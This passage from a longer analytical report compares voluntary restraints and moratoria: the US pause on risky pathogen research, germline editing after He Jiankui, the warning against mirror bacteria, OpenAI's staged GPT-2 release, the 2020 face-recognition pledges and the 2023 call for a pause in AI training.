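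Much of this had not been carried out by late November 2026. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, or until November 17, to publish guidance, though another passage in the same policy allows them 180. NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, to lift the suspension once both were in place. A week after the November date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. The suspension, which began as a stopgap in June 2025, had by then lasted 17 months.

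### What the pauses cost

According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups wanted to identify genetic changes that help bird flu spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses. Many virologists argue that stopping such work leaves the world less prepared for a pandemic. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, made the same argument against the 2026 policy. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

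Supporters of restrictions doubt that the most dangerous experiments deliver these benefits. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a December 2013 letter in which 56 scientists disputed the claimed benefits. Epstein accepts that basic research often has benefits nobody can foresee, and thinks that is a good reason to fund it when only money and effort are at stake. But he argues that if the research could cause a pandemic, the same reasoning could justify any risk. He would therefore require specific benefits that exceed the risks. He would also allow scientists to create a pandemic pathogen only if it could credibly arise in some other way, because otherwise the research would be the only likely source of the disease it was meant to prevent.

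How much a pause disrupts vaccine and surveillance work depends mostly on which research it covers. The 2012 moratorium covered one type of experiment on one virus, while the 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses and came close enough to vaccine development for the Wisconsin team to explain its timing. In 2016 the biosecurity board tried to reduce this overlap by listing surveillance and vaccine production among the activities that would not normally need extra review. The White House made the list an outright exemption in 2017 and removed it in 2024, reasoning that a dangerous virus needs review whatever the purpose of the work.

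The 2025 suspension reached much further. It included tuberculosis, an odd target for a measure against pandemics because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Huxiu reports that the government also halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, warned that the new policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government says the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. That may eventually protect some of the suspended projects, but their leaders have nobody to make that case to until the review body starts work.

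## Gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria

Biologists in two other fields asked for restraint before anyone had taken the step they feared, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made the flu viruses that caused the alarm. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit warned against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, but in 2018 a scientist in China announced that he had done so. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and which nobody can yet make.

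### The wording of 2015

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place. Most medical uses alter somatic cells, such as blood cells, and affect only the patient. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations can inherit the change. CRISPR, an editing tool that biologists adapted from bacteria in 2012, made both kinds much cheaper and easier. In 2015, Chinese researchers used it on human embryos in a laboratory dish, and that December scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington.

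*On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the summit organizers' closing statement, called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. Regulators would also have to oversee any such use. The statement said that laboratory research on embryos should continue, but that nobody should use the edited cells to establish a pregnancy.

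In practice this was a request to stop before pregnancy, but it was not a moratorium. The organizers did not ask laboratories or governments to commit to anything. They set no time limit, named nobody to decide when society had reached a consensus, and wanted to revisit the question regularly as science and opinion changed. In early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further and concluded that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague."

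### Who knew about He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, attended a small meeting on gene editing in California in early 2017. He told the participants that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior." Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee for approval to try it. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructs what followed from interviews, emails and a video.

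The plan was to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, in embryos from couples in which the man had HIV. The clinic would wash the virus out of the sperm, so the children were in no danger of catching it from their fathers. The edit was meant to protect them from infection later in life.

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on. Two of them were present in June 2017 when the first couples went through the consent forms, which described a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS." One was Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser. The other, the genome scientist Yu Jun, told Cohen he had been chatting with Deem about something else and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos.

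In January 2018 He Jiankui told Matthew Porteus, a Stanford pediatrician who had helped write the 2017 Academies report, that an ethics panel had approved the study. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why it was wrong, and thought he had talked his visitor out of it. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, also objected. Neither knew that the trial was well under way and that one attempt to transfer an edited embryo had already failed.

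In April He Jiankui emailed several scientists that a woman was pregnant. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, had advised against the experiment but now replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company, wrote that the edit put the child's health at risk without meeting a real medical need, and asked not to "be kept in the loop on this." Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to the company, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019). The Associated Press obtained Mello's emails through a public records request after the scandal broke.

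The woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018. He Jiankui did not enter the trial in a Chinese public registry until November 8, according to an Associated Press report reposted by East Tennessee State University. A reporter found the entry, and MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) appeared on November 25, two days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. The trial documents included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks.

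### Why nobody stopped it

The registry was the only source outsiders could consult, and it came too late to prevent the births. All earlier information was private. The people who received the emails had no authority over a clinic in Shenzhen, and some knew only part of the story. At least half a dozen scientists kept the secret because He Jiankui had asked them to. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that those who spoke publicly afterward had felt uneasy but defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions.

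Seven people had apparently signed the ethics approval, but the hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that its committee had never met on the matter. Anyone who checked only whether the approval existed would have been misled.

The bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui over dinner in Hong Kong whether he understood the published guidance on germline editing. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, blames scientific leaders for failing to draw a clear line. Richard Hynes, who co-wrote the 2017 report, replied that it did not authorize the experiment. Charo doubted that a moratorium would have changed He Jiankui's mind.

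Charo is probably right about He Jiankui, but a flat prohibition might have changed how his confidants behaved. When Quake saw that his former researcher was ignoring his advice, he urged him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory processes. That made sense only if those processes could end in approval. Under a flat prohibition, a scientist who heard of the plan would have had less reason to treat it as a question of getting approval.

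The law was also unclear. Chinese guidance to fertility clinics from 2003 prohibited such pregnancies, but MIT Technology Review noted that it might not have the force of law. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Prosecutors showed that his team had fabricated the ethics certificate, and that two of the eight women in the experiment had given birth to three babies in all. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* adds that he was banned for life from reproductive medicine. He had pleaded guilty to practicing medicine without the necessary qualifications, so the verdict did not punish him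 for ignoring the summit.

### A moratorium of five years, or ten

The Hong Kong summit's organizers condemned the experiment but did not call for a moratorium. In their *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018), they judged trials too risky "at this time" and proposed defining a "translational pathway" toward them, with standards for laboratory evidence and practitioners' competence.

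In *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, Cohen (2019) reports that 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries asked governments in March 2019 to pledge not to allow germline editing for a fixed period. They suggested five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment and had broad support at home. Somatic editing could continue, and so could research on embryos that nobody would implant. Eric Lander, one of the signers, said that the pledge would be voluntary and that the only penalty would be "international opprobrium."

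Paul Berg signed the 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. David Baltimore, who had joined him in the 1974 request on recombinant DNA, thought germline editing unsafe but saw no need for a moratorium and called the dispute semantic. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, argued that national laws already amounted to a global ban. She worried that a formal moratorium could reduce important research funding, and thought the word "moratorium" would only add to the confusion. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought investigating and punishing He Jiankui would deter others more effectively than a moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had helped develop CRISPR, did not sign either and supported the academies' work on international standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019).

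A statement quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* repeated Charo's point that a moratorium would not have deterred a man who acted secretly and against a clear consensus. But the 2019 proposal was aimed at governments, and a government that had pledged a moratorium would have had a reason to close the gaps in its own rules, even if the pledge would not have deterred him.

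The five years would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations asked for ten more. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials for it. These measures would involve gatekeepers, which the 2015 summit had not done. The organizations' members mostly develop somatic treatments, so they would give up little under the moratorium and could lose a great deal of public trust if another germline experiment went wrong.

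By November 2025 the same organizations were responding to companies that wanted to edit embryos. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) restates the call for a ten-year moratorium but adds conditions for ending it, including safety data from several generations of primates. The term and the conditions can conflict, because the ten years may end before anyone has the data. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* renewed the case for waiting "at least" ten years, which leaves the end date open.

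### The embryo-editing companies

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Preventive, based in California, raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

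NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a reporter's September visit to Origin's New York laboratory, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and test which editing tools might correct them. The work is at a very early stage. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift a ban that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos.

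Origin's laboratory work complies with the 2015 statement, since the organizers explicitly encouraged research that did not lead to pregnancy. The work also prepares the company to move quickly if the legal bar is lifted, much as the Soviet Union could prepare its 1961 tests without breaking the moratorium on explosions. American companies cannot lawfully start a trial at home, so it is hard to credit them with voluntary restraint. Charo now worries about "genome-editing tourism," in which clinics offer the procedure in countries with looser rules.

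### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed.

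In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be disastrous (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune defenses depend on the shapes of molecules and might fail to recognize the bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble attacking them. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections across many species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would be safe, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*. A 299-page technical report set out the reasoning.

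The evidence is indirect because nobody has observed a mirror organism. Such an organism would be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients found in nature. According to the Russian-language site KZ24 News, British scientific advisers have also pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

Some of the 38 authors were giving up a research goal of their own. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that members of the group had spent years working toward the technology they now opposed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. This makes the warning more credible than one from people with no stake in the research. It is harder to say how much work the warning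 stopped, because the authors expected a mirror bacterium to be 10 to 30 years away and could go on studying mirror-image molecules in the meantime.

The group planned further meetings in Britain and at the National University of Singapore to scrutinize its findings, according to the astrobiology news page *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. The Singapore conference took place on September 28, 2026. Earlier that year, KZ24 News reported, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board had warned that self-reproducing mirror cells might spread past natural barriers. In July the research organization RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND advised the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China,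 because a strategy confined to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants to keep useful mirror molecules and avoid a living mirror cell, but they disagree about the research in between. KZ24 News puts the main red line at a cell that can live and reproduce by itself. Zimmer (2024), reporting on the warning for The New York Times, described a call to ban research that could lead to such a cell. That ban would restrict laboratories at a much earlier stage.

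A ban only on the finished mirror cell would let a laboratory make nearly all the parts. RAND's analysts think the first successful experiment may also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, so a rule that applies only then leaves no margin for error. But a rule that applies earlier might stop chemists who want to make medicines. The Straits Times article favors limits on work "aimed at" mirror life. This would spare those chemists, but someone would have to judge a laboratory's intent, because the same mirror-image enzyme could serve either purpose.

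Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image biological systems, supports a cautious approach but doubts that anyone can make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Someone with that view has little reason to accept early limits on the research. Fermi first reacted to Szilard in a similar way in 1939, though he had much less time to reconsider.

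### Restraint before anyone has the ability

Mirror bacteria should be easier to renounce because nobody can make them yet. No company sells them, no patients are waiting for them, and a scientist who gives up the goal does not hand a finished discovery to a rival. But early compliance reveals very little, because even a laboratory that wanted to make a mirror cell could not do so now. If the 2024 warning has restrained scientists, the effect is in the grants they did not seek and the components they did not build.

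Germline editing had advanced much further by the time of the first summit. Scientists had already edited human embryos, and fertility clinics transferred embryos into patients every day, so a determined researcher only had to combine the two. Doudna thinks edited babies became inevitable when someone first used CRISPR on human embryos in 2015. If so, the summit's organizers asked for restraint only at the last step, after the difficult ones had been completed. The warning about mirror bacteria came at least a decade before anyone is expected to be able to make them, and the work needs large investments, which gives funders a chance to refuse.

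Some of the work toward mirror bacteria could also be checked before it is finished. The Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and The Economist has proposed controls on unusual biochemical components, according to KZ24 News. A supplier might notice a laboratory ordering a wide range of mirror-image components. A single order would prove little, since drug researchers need some of the same materials, and a well-equipped laboratory might make its own. RAND's analysts expect few reliable early warning signs. They recommend openness between laboratories, partly because they think secrecy would be both unworkable and destabilizing.

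The Hong Kong organizers proposed an international registry of planned and ongoing embryo-editing experiments. A registry helps outsiders follow honest researchers, but a missing entry could mean that no experiment exists or that someone is hiding one. The startups are easier to watch than He Jiankui was, because they need investors, donated embryos and eventually a change in the law. Visiting a New York laboratory still wouldn't show what a clinic abroad was doing. In 2019 the editors of *Nature* suggested creating a way for scientists to flag potentially dangerous research. This might have helped in Shenzhen, where dozens of people knew or suspected what He was doing, but the public learned of it from a reporter.

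## Early restraint by AI companies: GPT-2 and police face recognition

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but declined to publish the full version. A trained model is a file, so its owner can withhold it more easily than physicists could keep the idea of a chain reaction secret, though other researchers may be able to train a similar model. The following year, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their face-recognition software, largely over concerns about police use. These restrictions are harder for outsiders to verify than the withholding of GPT-2 because a company's customer list is private, while anyone could see when GPT-2 became public.

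### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper and a much smaller model.

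OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish their own version. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. It also promised to report back in six months, and it did.

In May, OpenAI settled on releasing larger and larger versions in stages. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, give the sizes as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI had first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use different figures.)

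Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the unpublished versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface, an early form of the limited releases of 2026. Solaiman and colleagues warned that each additional partner made a leak or theft more likely. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

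OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on November 5, The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. But another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

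Other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. In those last months, withholding GPT-2 probably did little to stop people from getting a powerful text generator.

### Two replications

OpenAI had made a decision about its own model and had not publicly asked anyone else to hold back. Outsiders who could build the same model had to choose whether to respect that decision.

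Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 on computers that Google lent free to researchers. He also spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He planned to release the model on July 1. Leahy (2019) explained his reasons in a post on June 6, and he invited anyone who disagreed to change his mind. A week later, he announced in a second post that he would not release it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion named after the second post, reproduces much of his reasoning.

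Three OpenAI researchers talked to Leahy for an hour. He found them respectful and learned more about the dangers, but still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument that hardly depended on GPT-2: someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Shlegeris later said he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had not announced his plan publicly.

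By withholding his model, Leahy gave up less than he had first thought. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares his model with OpenAI's on standard tests of how well they predict text, where lower scores are better. His model scored 43.79 to OpenAI's 18.67 on one test, and 109.47 to 8.63 on another. He doubted that it was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. But he thought that its faults were easy to fix and that somebody could still use it as a shortcut to a better model. One participant in the online discussion called his decision symbolic, and another pointed to a comment in which Leahy had agreed. He did what OpenAI would have wanted, but if his restraint had any effect, it came mostly from his choice not to improve the model.

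Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice. In August, OpenAI observed that nobody had publicly released a model the size of the full GPT-2, and they released one later that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if the model was hard to copy. They had no previous experience with language models, yet their version performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Google again provided the computing, which they estimated was worth about $50,000. Since many other people could also copy the model, they thought publication would do more good by helping researchers detect machine-written text.

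The two sides also had trouble communicating. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI was "largely unable" to find out how far other replication efforts had got. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model, but that it was often unclear whom to approach. OpenAI could not have sent a request to everyone able to copy GPT-2, because it did not know who they were. Joliot-Curie had a similar problem in 1939, when he could not tell how many physicists had agreed to keep quiet.

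Several developers held back without any formal request. Hugging Face, which builds language software, kept its largest conversational model private. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their news-writing model, GROVER, in stages. But one team did publish, and the others' caution couldn't make up for that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. When any of several people can act alone, the one most willing to act decides for everybody.

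Google supplied the computers for both replications, so it could have required its approval before the results were published. But Leahy recalled that he got access without any rigorous application, and the Brown team stated that Google's help did not imply that it endorsed their views.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later suspected that the strategy had backfired. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) argued that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. This fits the Brown students, whose post was subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too." GROVER, another of Clark's examples, fits less well because its developers also kept their largest versions private at first.

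Clark also doubted that stricter control would have achieved much. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later. Even if every capable laboratory had held back in 2019, the number of laboratories able to build the model would have grown quickly.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many language researchers complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to attract attention. Howard (2019) summarized these complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* the day after OpenAI announced the model. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* pointed out that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, which produced a burst of stories about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's own announcement was more restrained, citing "concerns about malicious applications"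 and acknowledging that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

The digital-rights group EFF had a different objection. It feared that other private laboratories would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even though the model itself was not especially risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

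OpenAI watched public forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no malicious code. The people involved showed little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues thought they had become interested because of press coverage of the announcement, which had warned about misuse. OpenAI could not monitor governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way.

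The lack of visible misuse does not settle the argument, because withholding the larger versions may have prevented some. But OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter version in August, and people found its text almost as credible as the full model's. If GPT-2 had been as useful to spammers and propagandists as OpenAI feared, signs of misuse would probably have appeared that autumn.

Clark largely conceded the point in 2024. Every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later, with much better systems and with less serious effects than he had expected. He also regretted that OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news articles but had not tested its claims about other misuses, such as impersonation. The critics were therefore mostly right about GPT-2, but their case against waiting was weaker, because the delay lasted only nine months and publication could not be undone.

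### Three pledges in four days

Face-recognition software compares a face in one image with stored photographs. Researchers had found that it made more mistakes with women and people of color, and police might arrest the wrong person because of a mistaken match. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced restrictions on the software within four days.

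IBM (2020) went first, on June 8, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told five members of Congress in a letter that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." He wrote that IBM also opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. The letter did not rule out sales to the police. Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use face recognition, and described AI as a powerful tool for law enforcement.

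Reporters understood the letter differently. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) dropped "general purpose" from its headline but kept it in the article. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* described IBM as "mostly exiting" the field. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) reproduced a news story that said IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, though Krishna's letter promised neither. Someone who relied on that story might accuse IBM of breaking its promise by doing work that the letter allowed.

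Amazon followed on June 10 with a statement of only a few sentences, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The text covers only "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology," although the title seems to bar the police from all of Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can identify objects as well as faces. Amazon exempted organizations that used Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. It hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Campaigners quoted by Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, dismissed the moratorium as a "public relations stunt."

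Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the third pledge the next day, saying the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was "a national law in place, grounded in human rights." Microsoft was not selling them any at the time, according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020). The pledge therefore stopped no existing sales, although it may have prevented later ones. Smith worried about what would happen if every responsible company left the market to less scrupulous competitors.

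| | What the company restricted | Who or what it excluded | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering "general purpose" face recognition and analysis software | No named customers; separately opposed listed abuses | No end stated |
| Amazon | Use of its face recognition | Police, with exemptions for groups helping trafficking victims and missing children | After one year; from May 2021, "until further notice" |
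| Microsoft | Sale of face recognition | Police departments in the United States | When a suitable national law is in place |

Small differences in wording change what each company may do. Amazon restricted use, so its pledge also applied to police forces that were already customers. Microsoft restricted sales, which leaves unclear whether another company could build a product with Microsoft's software and sell it to the police. Microsoft's pledge also applied only in the United States, whereas Amazon named no country.

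### Why the pledges are hard to check

Anyone can check whether a company still advertises a product. To check a ban on sales to certain customers, an outsider needs to know who is buying. To check a ban on certain uses, the outsider also needs to know what buyers do with the product, which even the seller may not know.

A police department could hire a contractor to search its video recordings, and the contractor could run Rekognition under its own account. Amazon's records would then show a software company as the customer, and the police department's would show a contract for video analysis. Searching for red cars would not break the 2020 pledge, but if the contractor searched for a suspect's face, the police would arguably be using Amazon's face recognition. Neither set of records would necessarily show which kind of search the contractor ran.

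The US Justice Department later disclosed an FBI project involving Rekognition. Whether the project was consistent with Amazon's moratorium depends on whether "police" includes a federal investigative agency, and whether the project analyzed faces or only other things in the images. Amazon did not define "police" or face recognition in its 2020 announcement, so even a public record that names both the agency and the product is not enough to establish a violation.

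IBM later took on a contract for face-matching software in Britain. A system built for one government customer is arguably not "general purpose," so the contract may be consistent with IBM's 2020 position, even though it sounds like a reversal. IBM could also maintain that matching a suspect's photograph against a database is not "mass surveillance." Krishna's letter left the company to interpret both phrases, much as American officials decided for themselves in 1959 that very small nuclear explosions were not tests.

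None of the three pledges now has a fixed end date. Amazon's originally did, but in May 2021 the company extended its moratorium until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). As far as outsiders can tell, Amazon kept the moratorium for longer than it had promised, but it can now lift it at any time. IBM's 2020 statement set no end date.

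Microsoft tied its pledge to the passage of a national law, which outsiders can observe, but it did not specify what the law must contain. If Congress passed one, Microsoft would decide whether it was sufficiently grounded in human rights for sales to begin. The company also had influence over the legislation. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, objected in 2020 that Microsoft was promoting state bills that would legitimize police face recognition. A state law would not meet the pledge's condition.

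## The 2023 call for a six-month AI pause and the pledges that followed

OpenAI and the face-recognition companies chose their own restrictions in 2019 and 2020. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, outsiders asked the whole industry to stop training more powerful models for six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Several later promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards to contain, but in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if its competitors continued.

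### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

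The signers did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, or how to tell whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4." This was a different test, since a larger model is not always more powerful, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. The organizers added that companies could keep using systems already on the market and that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research.

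The signers quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might need to limit the growth of their compute. The signers replied, "That point is now." They also cited human cloning, germline modification and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had paused. Two of these precedents were weaker than they sounded, because He Jiankui had ignored the warnings about germline editing, and the US government had enforced its 2014 gain-of-function pause by withholding grants, which AI companies did not need.

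### What the companies did

Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when it became news. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) concluded that the pause had not happened, and Gizmodo (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun.

Much of what the companies did in those months was outside the letter's scope, because the signers had not asked anyone to stop selling products or raising money. OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for the iPhone in May, and Amazon announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Google released PaLM 2 during the six months, but neither was clearly more powerful than GPT-4. Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI, which shows that they wanted to catch up, but not that they trained anything more powerful than GPT-4.

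Google's decision to train its next model, Gemini, is the clearest case of refusal. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had used. The company had not promised to pause, but the signers had asked it to.

OpenAI's compliance is harder to judge. That spring, Altman said the company was not training GPT-5, but he did not present this as agreeing to the request, and he was talking about only one future product. OpenAI could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 under another name, or prepared data and software for the next large run, without making his statement false. Outsiders also had no way to check the statement. Even if OpenAI trained nothing above the limit for six months, the letter may have had no effect, because a company that has just released a large model often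 needs time before it starts training the next.

Elon Musk, the best-known signer, launched a competing AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after the letter appeared (Fortune). He said he decided to "grow an AI in a good way" after seeing that development was unlikely to slow, Fortune reported in November. Starting a company did not breach the pause unless xAI trained something more powerful than GPT-4 before late September, but Musk was clearly preparing to compete. In June he had admitted that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

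The physicist Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies either. He thought executives were caught in a "race to the bottom." The letter is weak evidence of how companies would have answered a more practical request, because neither man expected it to succeed and nobody had worked out how competitors could stop together.

### Objections, and the effect on public debate

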